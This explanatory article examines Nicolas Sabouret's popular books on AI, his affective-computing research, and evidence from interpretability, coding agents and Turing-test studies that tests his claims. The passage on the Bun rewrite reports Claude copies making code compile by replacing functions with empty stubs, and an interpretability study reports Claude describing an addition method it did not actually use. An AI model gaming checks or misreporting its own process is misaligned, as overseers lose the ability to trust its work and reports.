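# Nicolas Sabouret's popular books on artificial intelligence

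## Sabouret's research and his books

Nicolas Sabouret is a professor of computer science at Université Paris-Saclay who writes books in French that explain artificial intelligence (AI) to general readers. His main books are *Comprendre l'intelligence artificielle* ("Understanding artificial intelligence", 2019) and *L'intelligence artificielle n'est pas une question technologique* ("Artificial intelligence is not a technological question", 2023). He revised the first in November 2025 and wrote the second, an essay, with the philosopher Laurent Bibard. Sabouret prefers the term "AI program" to "an AI", and uses it for a program that does a task people normally do by thinking. He thinks these programs only carry out instructions and have nothing like human intelligence, and that the danger lies in how people use them.

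When the first book came out he had spent more than a decade making software imitate human emotions and habits. His route there was indirect. He was keen on flying and began preparing for the national civil aviation examination, according to Université Paris-Saclay's *Nicolas Sabouret* (2021), until a class on types of programming language at Université Pierre et Marie Curie (UPMC) in Paris turned him towards computer science. He took his doctorate at LIMSI, a laboratory in Orsay that has since become part of a larger one, LISN. His subject was multi-agent systems, in which several programs act on their own account and interact. He wanted algorithms that could reason about code while it was running, so that a person could ask a program to explain what it was doing. (An algorithm is a precise list of steps for processing information; Sabouret compares it to a cooking recipe.)

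UPMC hired Sabouret as an associate professor in 2003. He became a full professor in 2012 and moved to Université Paris-Sud, now Université Paris-Saclay, and to the engineering school CentraleSupélec. In December 2021 he was director of Paris-Saclay's graduate school of computer science, which covers master's courses and 22 laboratories.

From 2006 he worked mainly in affective computing, the branch of computer science that deals with recognising, simulating or expressing emotions and social behaviour. He told the university that this work let him explore "the irrational part of humans" after a thesis about rational reasoning.

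### The TARDIS job interviewer

The European project TARDIS, for example, produced a game in which people aged 18 to 25 at risk of exclusion practise job interviews with a virtual agent, an animated character that talks with a person and shows expressions or gestures. Youth organisations already ran coaching workshops for this, but they were expensive, needed trained staff and made nervous young people discuss their weaknesses in front of others. The university says Sabouret led the project from 2010 to 2013, but the European funding came from a 2011 call, and the team was still building parts of the system when it described them in 2014.

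In the simulated job interview, software first analyses the trainee's voice through a headset microphone, measuring loudness, pitch, speed, the length of each stretch of speech and the pause before it. *Interpreting social cues to generate credible affective reactions of virtual job interviewers* (Jones, Sabouret and colleagues, 2014) concentrates on the voice because people in mock interviews showed few or no bodily signals that the sensors could reliably detect, as job applicants tend to hide what they feel.

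The program then compares the measurements with what the designers consider suitable at that point in an interview. It combines the weighted differences into an index that runs from −1 for a poor performance to +1 for a good one. A very short reply to "do you have any weaknesses?" scores close to −1. Speaking too loudly counts against the trainee because it may sound aggressive, and a long silence before answering counts against them because it may seem like hesitation. Since people talk differently, the program uses at least the first three turns to establish how the trainee usually talks, then looks for departures from that.

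Each question also has an expected score, which is near 1 for an easy opener such as "Did you find us easily?". Rules that the researchers wrote by hand compare the expected and actual scores and set the recruiter's emotions, among them relief, disappointment and anger. Every one of these emotions is a number between 0 and 1. They feed gradually into a mood, so that five rounds of anger produce a "hostile" recruiter. Mood and a fixed personality profile together determine the recruiter's social attitude, meaning the style that colours an exchange, such as warm, distant or contemptuous. Sabouret, Jones and colleagues (2014), in *Expressing social attitudes in virtual agents for social training games*, give the rule for each attitude. For friendliness, if either the recruiter's agreeableness or its "exuberant" mood exceeds 0.5, then

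friendly = max(agreeableness, exuberant mood).

The program keeps whichever value is higher, so mood can outweigh personality. A recruiter with a mild character will still adopt an aggressive attitude once its mood is hostile enough.

The recruiter's attitude affects both the choice of topic and the animation. The program keeps a score for each topic and adds a fraction of the performance index to it after every relevant answer. A recruiter with a negative attitude tends to choose topics that the trainee handled badly, while one with a positive attitude tends to choose those that went well. To animate the recruiter, the program rates the attitude on two scales, friendliness and dominance, and picks matching gestures, gaze and head movements. Large, frequent gestures and a raised head convey dominance. A smile, a turn of the head and a shift of gaze can signal amusement or embarrassment, depending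 on their order.

To learn how real recruiters behave, the team filmed nine interviews between five professional recruiters and nine job seekers. Four of the recordings did not show the recruiter. When Sabouret and his colleagues described the model, they had annotated three of the other five, about 50 minutes in all, which is little evidence for general rules about what an attitude looks like.

In 2015 Sabouret and five colleagues tested the result on 83 participants, who watched videos of three recruiters: one that followed a script, one that reacted emotionally, and one that also adapted its social attitude. The participants noticed the attitudes, which affected how credible they found the character. Emotional expressions had an immediate effect, whereas attitudes made more difference after a few turns of conversation. The test measured viewers' impressions of the recruiter, not whether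 practice with TARDIS helps anyone to get a job. A YMCA in south-west London volunteered to pilot the system. In *Opening Up a Universe of Employment Possibilities*, a feature from CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, the YMCA's coordinator praised the chance to practise, but the feature contains no measured outcomes either.

CORDIS also credited the system with a "sophisticated emotional model" that lets it "understand how the user is feeling". Jones and colleagues, who created the system, were more cautious, writing that it "has no understanding of the youngster's actual answers" and follows a predetermined scenario. A trainee who spoke at the right pace and volume could therefore do rather well regardless of what they said.

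### Household electricity and generated faces

Sabouret has applied simulation to more ordinary behaviour in SMACH, a project with the French electricity company EDF. To learn when households use power, energy planners often rely on surveys in which people record their day in ten-minute episodes. These surveys miss short activities like boiling a kettle and contain little about how family members affect one another. In *A multi-sourced data and agent-based approach for complementing Time Use Surveys* (2023), Schumann, Reynaud and colleagues gave each simulated resident a set of daily tasks with preferred times and durations. At every simulated minute, each resident recalculates the priority of the unfinished tasks and takes up the most pressing one. Adding up the power used by the appliances gives a curve of electricity demand. The researchers drew on national statistics and on close observation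 of real homes, including one where a mother interrupted her work on the clean laundry 18 times in under two hours, largely to look after her children. They report that SMACH now separates weekdays from weekends better and that its simulated curves match real consumption more closely than before.

His recent work on virtual agents relies on machine learning, in which one program builds or adjusts another from data, so that nobody has to write every rule by hand. In *Mitigation of gender bias in automatic facial non-verbal behaviors generation* (2024), Delbosc, Ochs and colleagues, including Sabouret, trained a neural network to produce head movements, gaze and facial expressions from recorded speech. The training data came from actors in a French theatre programme about discrimination. The researchers suspected that the network would also learn differences between how men and women move their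 faces, and they trained a second program, a classifier, to guess a speaker's gender from the movements alone.

The classifier was right for 90% of the real recordings and 81% of the generated behaviour, although the team had not designed the network to treat men and women differently. To remove the difference, they attached another gender classifier during training and reversed its learning signal, which pushed the network towards movements that were harder to classify by gender. The original classifier's accuracy on the new output fell to 49%, about chance. This figure somewhat overstates the correction's success, because the classifier now labelled roughly two thirds of all segments as female, including 224 of the 344 from the male speaker. By its measure, the corrected behaviour was more feminine than neutral. The test recordings also featured only one man and one woman.

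Thirty French volunteers then rated the believability of animated characters' behaviour from 0 to 100. Overall, the correction did not significantly change the ratings, but it opened a gap between the sexes, with male characters averaging 54 and female characters 45. Delbosc and colleagues attribute this to stronger expectations about how women should behave, which is plausible, though their experiment did not test it. The result leaves designers to choose between reproducing a stereotype and accepting a female character that people find less convincing. Sabouret and the same group have since worked on measurement. *Automatic objective metric for the optimization of nonverbal behavior generative models* (Delbosc, Sabouret and colleagues, 2025) ranks generated behaviour on several measures of fidelity and variety at once, because panels of human judges cost too much to consult at every step.

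### The books for general readers

Sabouret had been explaining computer science to the public since his early years at UPMC, where he brought his department into the national science festival. His 2019 book continued this work at a time when the French media were covering AI heavily. Ellipses, a Paris publisher, published the 196-page book with drawings by Lizete De Assis, a computer scientist and artist. CRC Press published an English edition, *Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, in 2020.

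Sabouret divides the English version into 17 chapters, most of them with playful titles. Chapter 2 covers the Turing test, the mathematician Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether its conversation passes for a person's. Next come "Lost in the Woods", "Winning at Chess" and "Darwin 2.0", followed by a group of chapters on learning, including "Taking an AI by the Hand" and "Learning to Read", and then the game of Go. He does not reach strong AI, a hypothetical machine with a mind, understanding or consciousness like a person's, until chapter 15. Writers often confuse it with general AI, a single system that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks, whether or not it is conscious. Chapter 16 is titled "Is There Cause for Concern?", and the last chapter is "Even More AI!". This order suits his purpose because readers learn about the methods before he discusses the fears.

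The second edition appeared on 18 November 2025 under a longer title, *Comprendre l'intelligence artificielle et les IA génératives* (2025), and has grown to 240 pages. It adds coverage of generative AI, systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code after training on very large collections of examples. In the introduction, included in an extract released by Ellipses (2025), Sabouret recalls that he aimed in 2019 to demystify people's relationship with AI. He thinks calming the debate is as urgent as ever, now that thunderous announcements come every week.

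The book's tone is cheerful and a little teasing. Sabouret likens the alarm over AI to the reception of the first weaving looms, which some people called the devil's machine while others looked forward to clothes that made themselves. He responds to the 2016 victory of AlphaGo, Google's Go program, over the champion Lee Sedol by asking whether anyone is surprised that a car can outrun Usain Bolt. He had made the same comparison in the university's profile four years earlier, using Carl Lewis and a Renault 4. He also wants readers to share his wonder at what he calls an extraordinary tool.

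The essay with Bibard grew out of the first book, which led to Sabouret being invited to a popular science event at ESSEC, a French business school where Bibard teaches management and philosophy. Sabouret heard him speak there about what characterises human beings, and found that heimply expressed some ideas Sabouret had struggled to put into words. The two began to meet for coffee every month or two, and eventually Bibard suggested recording their conversations. They wanted to publish a dialogue, but their publisher, Éditions de l'Aube, advised against it, so they produced a joint text instead. The 144-page book came out in April 2023, and a paperback followed in 2024. Sabouret and Bibard argued at some length over the term "artificial intelligence". Bibard did not want to use it at all, but Sabouret persuaded him by explaining its history.

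These details come from Bruno Mermet (2024), a computer scientist at Université Le Havre-Normandie, who interviewed both men and reviewed the essay under its own title in *1024*, the bulletin of the French computer science society. According to Mermet, the book starts with a familiar irritation, companies replacing their advisers with software that can handle only standard cases. It then discusses the nature of intelligence, the mathematical limits of computation, responsibility, jobs and the need for education about AI at every level. Mermet welcomed the book's contribution to the public debate, complaining that everyone now claims expertise and that television programmes often reduce AI to generative AI.

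Mermet thinks an open-minded computer scientist will learn little that is new, but he does not hold this against the authors, because teaching such readers was never their aim. These readers will still gain a better way of explaining AI to people outside the field, along with questions about matters such as autonomy and the part emotions play in decisions. Mermet calls Sabouret a colleague from his own research community, so the review is friendly, but it is more useful than the publisher's advertising for the 2025 edition, which promises "simple words and amusing illustrations". The 2019 book was translated within about a year, and speaking invitations followed. Both indicate real interest, but they do not show how well the book's explanations work for readers.

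Mermet also gave ChatGPT the title of the essay and a line or two about each author, and asked for a summary. The reply listed the definition of intelligence, the effects on work and the economy, ethics and responsibility, and the governance of AI. Sabouret rated it poorly. He said that he and Bibard had not defined intelligence, had touched on work only in passing, had written about the responsibility of people rather than machines, and had hardly dealt with governance. Yet Mermet's own review mentions passages on intelligence, employment and responsibility, so the list was closer to the book than Sabouret allowed.

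## Why Sabouret says AI programs only follow instructions

Sabouret makes his case in the first chapter of the 2025 edition, starting with school arithmetic. To add 346 and 78, a child writes the numbers in columns, adds the units, notes the carry, moves on to the tens and ends with 424. This method is an algorithm, and an engineer can wire it into a calculator that adds any two numbers but does nothing else.

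Sabouret then treats the algorithm itself as information, an idea he credits to the English inventor Charles Babbage (1791–1871). If a machine receives both the numbers and a coded description of what to do with them, it can add or multiply, depending on the description. A computer is such a machine, and a program is an algorithm written in a language the machine can process.

Alan Turing gave a mathematical model of such machines in 1936. A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, each holding one symbol, and a numbered list of instructions. In Sabouret's example, a machine following instruction 1267 moves one square to the right and goes to instruction 3146 if it reads a 0. If it reads a 1, it writes a 0, moves one square to the left and repeats instruction 1267. He compares this to a gamebook, an adventure story in which the reader follows instructions such as "note down a sword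 and turn to page 37". The reader of a gamebook chooses whether to open the chest or enter the dragon's lair, but the machine makes no choices and only follows its written instructions. Sabouret adds that Turing proved his machines could carry out any algorithm. Turing in fact proved that one such machine can imitate all the others. The claim that Turing machines can carry out every algorithm is an unproven thesis, though nearly all computer scientists accept it.

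Sabouret uses a definition of AI from Marvin Minsky, who helped found the field in the 1950s. Minsky described AI as building programs for tasks that people currently do better because the tasks need high-level mental processes such as learning, organising memory and critical reasoning. This definition doesn't require a program to work as a person does. Sabouret still finds it frustrating, because a task stops counting as AI once a machine does it as well as a person. People no longer marvel at a GPS that can find a route, for example. He likes a 1979 definition from the magazine *La Recherche* less, because it describes AI as giving computers intellectual capacities comparable to ours, which he calls fantasy. In his view, the machine applies an algorithm that a human wrote, so any intelligence involved is the programmer's.

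### Programs that write programs

Sabouret says machine learning programs also only follow instructions, even though no human writes the final program. A program is data, so another program can build or change it. In the gamebook analogy, the author tells the reader to replace certain words on the page or write new instructions on the blank pages at the back, and the reader is still obeying the author. Some changes ruin the book, and an instruction to change every "e" to a "w" would soon make it impossible to continue. An instruction can also depend on what happened earlier, such as which object the reader picked up first. Similarly, the program that machine learning produces depends on the data it was given, so badly chosen data will produce a bad program.

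Sabouret's claim is correct as a description of the mechanics, and it fits the neural networks behind today's chatbots. A network is a long series of arithmetic operations with up to billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers write a training procedure that repeatedly adjusts those numbers to improve the output, and the finished network then carries out the arithmetic exactly. But nobody writes the resulting behaviour. "It follows its algorithm" is true of a network whether it translates well or badly, so the phrase can't be used to predict what a particular network will do.

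Sabouret's own example, addition, shows the gap. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company's researchers looked inside its large language model Claude 3.5 Haiku (a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next). To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the rough size of the answer along one path while working out the last digit along another. When asked how it had reached 95, it described the school method of carrying the one. It had learned to give the textbook method as an explanation but had learned a different way to add.

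The same researchers, who had trained Claude, set out to show that it did not plan its rhymes, and found that it did. Before it began the second line of a couplet, the network had already activated the concept "rabbit" to rhyme with "grab it". When they suppressed that concept, the line ended in "habit" instead. Their method captures only part of the computation, and analysing a prompt of a few dozen words takes hours of human work.

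Sabouret would reply that the result still depends on human instructions and human data. That is true, since Anthropic's staff designed the training and people wrote most of the text. But a result can depend on people's instructions without those people having written it. In his introduction, Sabouret mentions that AlphaGo played a move no human player had anticipated. Its programmers deserve credit for the method that found the move, but they could not have supplied the move themselves. Attributing the intelligence to them therefore explains why AlphaGo exists better than it explains how AlphaGo plays.

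### Does each problem need its own program?

Sabouret also argues that no AI program could solve every problem, because each problem needs a specific program and suitable data. He compares expecting one to do so with expecting a racing car to beat eggs and do the laundry. His main example is AlphaGo, for which Google's engineers spent years on a first program that studied games of Go and produced a second program that chose moves. To get a program that plays chess, he says, computer scientists would have to modify the first program, describe the rules of chess and explain how to analyse a chessboard.

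AlphaGo's successors had weakened this example before his first edition came out. In 2017 DeepMind, the Google laboratory behind AlphaGo, presented AlphaZero, which used one method to learn Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself, without human games. DeepMind still supplied the rules and trained a separate network for each game, so Sabouret's point still applied to each trained program, but much less to the method. MuZero, which followed in 2019, did not receive the rules. It learned to predict how a game would unfold, and the same method also worked for dozens of Atari video games. It still had to be given the legal moves in the current position and the score.

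Adapting the method to a new game did not require a large company either. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes AlphaZero General, a small version that Thakoor and colleagues wrote for a course project. It covers tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, Gobang (five in a row) and Othello on a smaller board. These games are far simpler than Go, but the project suggests that adapting the method to each new game took little work.

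Language models are a harder case for Sabouret, because a single trained network handles many tasks without retraining. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) examined how Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model from Meta, answers questions like "what month is six months after August?". The model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February, rather than moving around an internal circle of 12 months as the researchers had expected. It uses the same mechanism for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. The researchers traced the addition to 28 artificial neurons, about 0.2% of those in one part of one layer.

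These neurons do not add in columns. As Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* explains, the model represents a number by its remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and several larger numbers, and adds each kind of remainder separately. For 6 + 8 the remainders are:

(6 + 8) mod 2 = 0

(6 + 8) mod 5 = 4

(6 + 8) mod 10 = 4

Together with the results for the larger divisors, they identify 14. To check that the model relied on this, Feucht and colleagues copied the internal state from "6 + 8" into an unrelated question about months. The model then tended to answer "February". They could also steer its answers by changing the remainders directly, but only after amplifying the signal tenfold, so their account of the mechanism is probably incomplete.

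Llama is unreliable on the month questions. It got 82% of them right for offsets of up to a year, and some of its errors came after it had already found the correct sum. The experiment is still evidence against the rule of one program per problem, since the model uses the same mechanism for four kinds of question and no engineer assigned it to any of them. Sabouret's claim about data holds up better. A general model needs an enormous range of examples, even though nobody has to collect a separate set for each question.

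### AI programs that write software

Sabouret also writes that computers are a long way from writing, by themselves, programs for problems they were not designed to solve. He thinks there are too many kinds of data and too many rules. His claim was reasonable in 2019, but it was doubtful by the time he repeated it in November 2025, and work from 2026 makes it very hard to defend.

Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript, consisted of 535,496 lines of code in the programming language Zig. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner moved it to another language, Rust, in 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. One copy wrote each change, and at least two others, which saw the change but not the reasoning behind it, looked for reasons it was wrong. The first full draft produced about 16,000 compiler errors, which the copies divided among themselves. Bun's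 whole test suite eventually passed on all six platforms. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, and Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and he used one of its unreleased models, so he had an interest in the outcome. But the rewritten program was in everyday use. The programmer Simon Willison checked his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and found the names of 563 Rust source files and an unreleased Bun version number in it (Willison, 2026).

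A defender of Sabouret could point to how much Sumner contributed. He spent three hours working out translation rules with Claude before any coding began, and he watched the process for most of the 11 days. When copies of Claude began undoing one another's work, or got code to compile by replacing functions with empty stubs, he had the instructions changed. Bun's tests contained more than a million checks, and the old code already defined what the new code should do. Even so, the port introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. "Right instructions and right data" describes the process fairly well, but the claim about design does not fit, because nobody had built Claude to translate Bun.

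Other projects needed less guidance. In February 2026, Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* reported that Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had set 16 copies of Claude to build a compiler from scratch with minimal supervision. A compiler turns code that people write into instructions that a machine can run. The agents produced 100,000 lines in two weeks, for about $20,000. However, they were working on a familiar problem, since C compilers are among the best-documented programs.

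A smaller test is closer to Sabouret's own example, AlphaGo. In *Frontier coding agents can now implement an AlphaZero...* (2026), four coding agents each had three hours on consumer hardware to write a program that would teach itself Connect Four using AlphaZero's method. The resulting players faced an established Connect Four solver. Those from Claude Opus 4.7 won seven of eight games when they moved first, while those from each other agent won at most two of eight. In January 2026, no leading agent could reliably complete the task. Connect Four is much easier than Go, and the method had been public for years. But in Sabouret's account of AlphaGo, engineers write the program that creates the player, and in this test an AI program wrote it.

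There is still plenty of software that AI systems cannot write. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, discusses MirrorCode, a test in which AI systems must recreate existing programs. They never fully reproduced 8 of the 25 targets, including 4 on which they never reached even 99%. Sabouret could also answer that a general model is designed for all kinds of programming, so none of these cases is a problem "it was not designed for". But that reply would make his sentence empty, because no result could then count against it.

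### The Turing test and the chatbots

In chapter 2, Sabouret asks how anyone could measure a machine's intelligence. An encyclopaedia contains the year of Moscow's founding and a calculator multiplies 26,534 by 347 in an instant, yet nobody calls either intelligent. People also understand what others leave unsaid. If they hear that the baker has run out of flour, they understand that there will be no bread. He thinks an IQ test would not settle the matter, because a person would first have to translate the questions for the computer, and the score might reflect the translation, the data or the programmer's ability.

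Turing's 1950 proposal avoids measuring intelligence directly. It adapts a parlour game in which a man and a woman sit in separate rooms, both claim to be the woman, and the other guests send in written questions to find out who is lying. In Turing's version, a computer and a person answer by keyboard, and the judge must tell which is which. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that Turing asked whether judges would go wrong as often as they do in the game with a man and a woman. The five-minute limit and 70% figure that people often quote as the pass mark come from a separate prediction he made about machines around the year 2000.

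The first chatbot Sabouret describes is ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in 1966. It looks for keywords and replies with a stock phrase on the same theme. If a user asks about its mother, for example, it offers to talk about the user's family. When no keyword matches, it turns the question back on the user. Weizenbaum objected when people treated ELIZA as a candidate for Turing's test. Researchers did test PARRY, a 1970s program that imitated a patient with paranoia, to see whether judges could tell it from a person.

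Sabouret then describes the Loebner Prize, for which Hugh Loebner in 1990 offered $100,000 and a solid gold medal for the first chatbot that could pass as human. Nobody won them. Sabouret says the official judges are experts who can unmask a chatbot in fewer than five questions. He dates the annual contest to 2006, but it began in 1991 and last took place in 2019, before ChatGPT existed. His claim about the judges therefore fits an older generation of chatbots, most of which ran on hand-written rules. The free extract from Ellipses ends on page 26, just as he reaches ALICE, a chatbot from the 1990s, and the rest of the chapter may update the claim.

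In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego reported that modern systems had succeeded where the Loebner entrants failed. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the work in 2026. The first two experiments had 126 student and 158 online participants, according to Dolan (2026) in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*. Each judge chatted with a person and a program simultaneously on a split screen, and after five minutes had to say which was human. Some models received only a short explanation of the game. Others also received a "persona", instructions to act as an introverted young person who knew internet slang. A third experiment, with 205 new participants, allowed 15 minutes.

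| Program | Judged human, 5 minutes, with persona | Judged human, 5 minutes, no persona | Judged human, 15 minutes, with persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% | – |
| GPT-5 | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 56% | 38% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | – | 21% | – |
| ELIZA (takes no instructions) | – | 23% | 17% |

Random guessing would give 50%, so judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the actual human. But the judges were students and paid volunteers, and the experiments don't show whether a Loebner judge would have done better. Most of them made small talk, and they took typing errors and gaps in knowledge as signs of a person. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". This is close to Sabouret's view that Turing's test is only meant to tell a machine from a person.

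The persona also matters for his larger argument. Without it, GPT-4.5 lost most of its games, which suggests that the models depended on researchers to tell them how to seem human. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) removed most of that help. They gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same game description that human players received and had it write its own role instructions, adding only a rule to match the length of the human's answers. They predicted that the model would fail the test, which was in Finnish, a language with far less training data available than English.

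In 36 games, 17 judges identified the human, 16 chose the program and 3 were undecided. They asked about five questions each on average, roughly as many as Sabouret allows an expert. With so few games, the study could have missed a modest ability to spot the machine. Judges who relied on language did worst, because they took colloquial Finnish as proof of a human author. Questions about the known weaknesses of language models seemed to work better, so a judge with expert knowledge may still have an advantage, though that result fell just short of statistical significance.

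## Whether a computer could reproduce human intelligence

Sabouret often tells audiences that there is no intelligence in artificial intelligence, no learning in machine learning and no neurons in neural networks. He repeated the slogan in his interview with Mermet, just after Bibard said that, strictly speaking, there is no artificial intelligence, only calculation.

He is right about the neurons. A neuron in the brain is a living cell that exchanges electrical and chemical signals with other cells. An artificial neuron is a short piece of arithmetic. It multiplies each input x by a weight w, adds up the results and a constant b, and puts the total through a simple function f:

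output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Whether machine learning programs learn depends on what "learning" means. Tom Mitchell, who wrote a standard textbook on the subject in 1997, counts a program as learning if its performance at a task improves with experience, and machine learning programs meet this definition. Sabouret objects that the name makes people imagine programs working on their own, when really one program builds another by following instructions. But following instructions doesn't rule out learning, since a pupil who works through a teacher's exercises is also learning.

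The claim about intelligence is harder to assess, because Sabouret does not define the term. In a June 2023 interview with Altissia, a language-learning company, he called the definition a difficult question, then said it was certain that machines calculate and do not "think". That assumes thinking is not a kind of calculation, which many philosophers dispute. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* uses the term computationalism for the view that all thought is computation. A computationalist would agree that machines calculate but would not accept this as a reason to deny that they think.

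Sabouret has a broad picture of human intelligence. It includes doctors' use of past experience to make a diagnosis and people's ability to tell friends the story of a novel without repeating its words. He told Mermet that it also involves emotions and the whole body. He does not deny that machines can do some of this, and told Université Paris-Saclay that as a student he was fascinated that they could reproduce rational reasoning. He also sees a continuity between human and animal intelligence, and says that he and Bibard were writing about the intelligence of living beings in general. If only living beings can be intelligent, the slogan is true by definition, whatever a computer can do.

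### Mermet's argument and the two replies

Sabouret and Bibard argue in their essay that a machine cannot reproduce human intelligence. Mermet asked them to find the flaw in the following argument:

1. Human intelligence comes from the workings of the brain.
2. The brain is a network of neurons that runs on electrochemical processes.
3. A computer can reproduce any electrochemical process.

Therefore a computer can reproduce human intelligence.

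Bibard thinks the mistake is to locate intelligence in the brain. He recalled interrupting a student who began a sentence with "My brain…" to tell her that if he saw 30 brains on the tables in front of him, he would run away. He said that he teaches people, and that nobody has seen a human brain work outside a body. He added that there are neurons even in the stomach, and that for Taoists eating and thinking are the same process.

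But a body is also a physical system, so Bibard's reply means that the simulation would have to be bigger, but doesn't show that it is impossible. The simulation may not even have to be much bigger. People can still think after surgeons remove their stomachs, so the neurons there can hardly be essential.

Sabouret shares some of Bibard's doubts but is willing to accept the premise about the brain, as long as "brain" means the centre of the nervous system, where the emotions arrive. He objects mainly to the claim that a computer can reproduce any electrochemical process. Each operation in a simulation takes time, he says, and the total time would be astronomical.

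This objection concerns the resources required, so it leaves open whether a computer could reproduce human intelligence in principle. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, makes the same distinction in reply to a book by Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith. Landgrebe and Smith argue that general AI must fail because nobody can perfectly model the human neurocognitive system. Rapaport answers that they have shown this to be impossible in practice with today's mathematics, but not logically impossible.

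### How much computing a brain would take

The computing power needed depends on how much detail the simulation includes. A human brain contains roughly 10²⁶ atoms, and simulations of molecules usually advance in steps of about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds). Simulating every atom for one second of brain activity would therefore take 10²⁶ × 10¹⁵ = 10⁴¹ updates. The largest supercomputers perform about 10¹⁸ operations a second, so even at one operation per update they would need 10²³ seconds, more than 200,000 times the age of the universe. Sabouret is clearly right if the simulation must include this much detail.

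Most researchers who model brains simulate neurons and synapses, the junctions between neurons, not atoms. In the simplest models, a neuron adds up its inputs and fires an electrical pulse, or spike, when the total passes a threshold. More detailed models also include the channels that let charged particles through the cell's membrane. A brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. If each one handles between 0.1 and 1 spikes a second, and each spike takes between 1 and 100 operations to process, the total is between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations a second.

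In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) considers that range plausible. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods, including one that uses the brain's energy consumption to set an upper limit. He concluded that 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain, and that there was less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10²¹. When he wrote, the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku could already perform about 4 × 10¹⁷.

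Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, warns that his figures are rough and that the experts he found may have leaned towards low estimates. He also assumes that the right software is available, though it may be very hard to create. He was estimating what it takes to match the brain's performance, which could be much easier than copying a particular brain.

Others estimate that far more computing power would be needed. *Comments on The Singularity Is Nowhere Near*, a post on the Alignment Forum, discusses an estimate by the AI researcher Tim Dettmers that running the brain's algorithms would take at least 10²¹ operations a second. Dettmers thought computers would not reach this speed this century, which now looks too pessimistic. In 2024 the company xAI opened a data centre with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the low precision that AI programs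 use. Together they can perform about 10²⁰ operations a second, a tenth of his figure.

At the coarser level, then, computing time is a weak objection, and recent work on brain emulation points to other obstacles. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes an emulation, which reproduces the internal causes of a brain's behaviour at a chosen level of detail, from a simulation that only matches the behaviour. In its example, a language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but would probably make something up if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out. An emulation of the writer's brain would find the memory or report that there was none.

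Researchers have already run simplified simulations approaching the scale of a human brain on large clusters of graphics chips. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the hardware for simulating mammal brains is now limited mainly by memory and the speed of the connections between chips, and less by processing power. The shortage of data is more serious. Nobody has yet recorded every spike from even 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Biologists have mapped the wiring of whole fruit fly brains, but the maps mostly lack the chemical information that would show how strongly one neuron affects another.

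The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first complete map, of the worm *C. elegans*, to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 each, mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and mammals' neurons are larger and harder to trace.

Zanichelli and colleagues say that nobody knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs. Neurons and synapses might be enough, or the emulation might also have to include hormones, the brain's non-neuronal cells or the states of individual molecules. Mermet's premise about "any" electrochemical process is stronger than his argument requires, because a computer would only have to reproduce the processes that matter for intelligence. Sabouret's objection succeeds if those processes include the behaviour of single molecules throughout the brain, and fails otherwise.

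The philosopher John Searle raised a different difficulty. A computer simulation of digestion does not digest anything, so there is no reason to assume that a simulation of thinking thinks. Whether a simulation has the ability it simulates probably depends on the ability. A simulated calculator does add, but whether a simulated brain would feel anything is a question about consciousness, which estimates of computing power cannot settle.

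Much of this matters less to Sabouret's account of AI than the interview suggests. He says that AI methods sometimes look nothing like what a sensible person would do, and he told Altissia that machines can outperform people on some tasks, such as solving a sudoku in a millisecond. So even if nobody ever simulates a brain, a computer might still use other methods to do everything that people do with their brains. To rule that out, Sabouret would need to show a limit that applies to every program, however it works.

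### Chess, complexity and undecidability

He and Bibard offer limits of this kind. Mermet reports that their essay draws on two areas of computer science: complexity, the study of how much time and memory a problem requires, and undecidability, which concerns problems no algorithm can solve in every case.

Planning a round trip through several cities shows how complexity can make it impractical for a computer to check every possibility. For n cities there are (n − 1)!/2 possible round trips, where (n − 1)! is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to n − 1. Ten cities give 181,440 trips, which a computer can check almost instantly. Twenty-five cities give about 3 × 10²³, which would take around ten million years to check at a billion trips a second.

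Sabouret's favourite example is chess. Bibard told Mermet that he loves how clearly Sabouret explains that there are more possible games of chess than atoms in the visible universe. The usual figure for the number of games comes from the mathematician Claude Shannon, who estimated in 1950 that each pair of moves, one by White and one by Black, offers about 1,000 possibilities. A game of 40 such pairs then gives 1,000⁴⁰, or 10¹²⁰, possibilities. The visible universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. If every atom were a computer that checked a trillion games a second, checking them all would still take more than 20 billion times the age of the universe.

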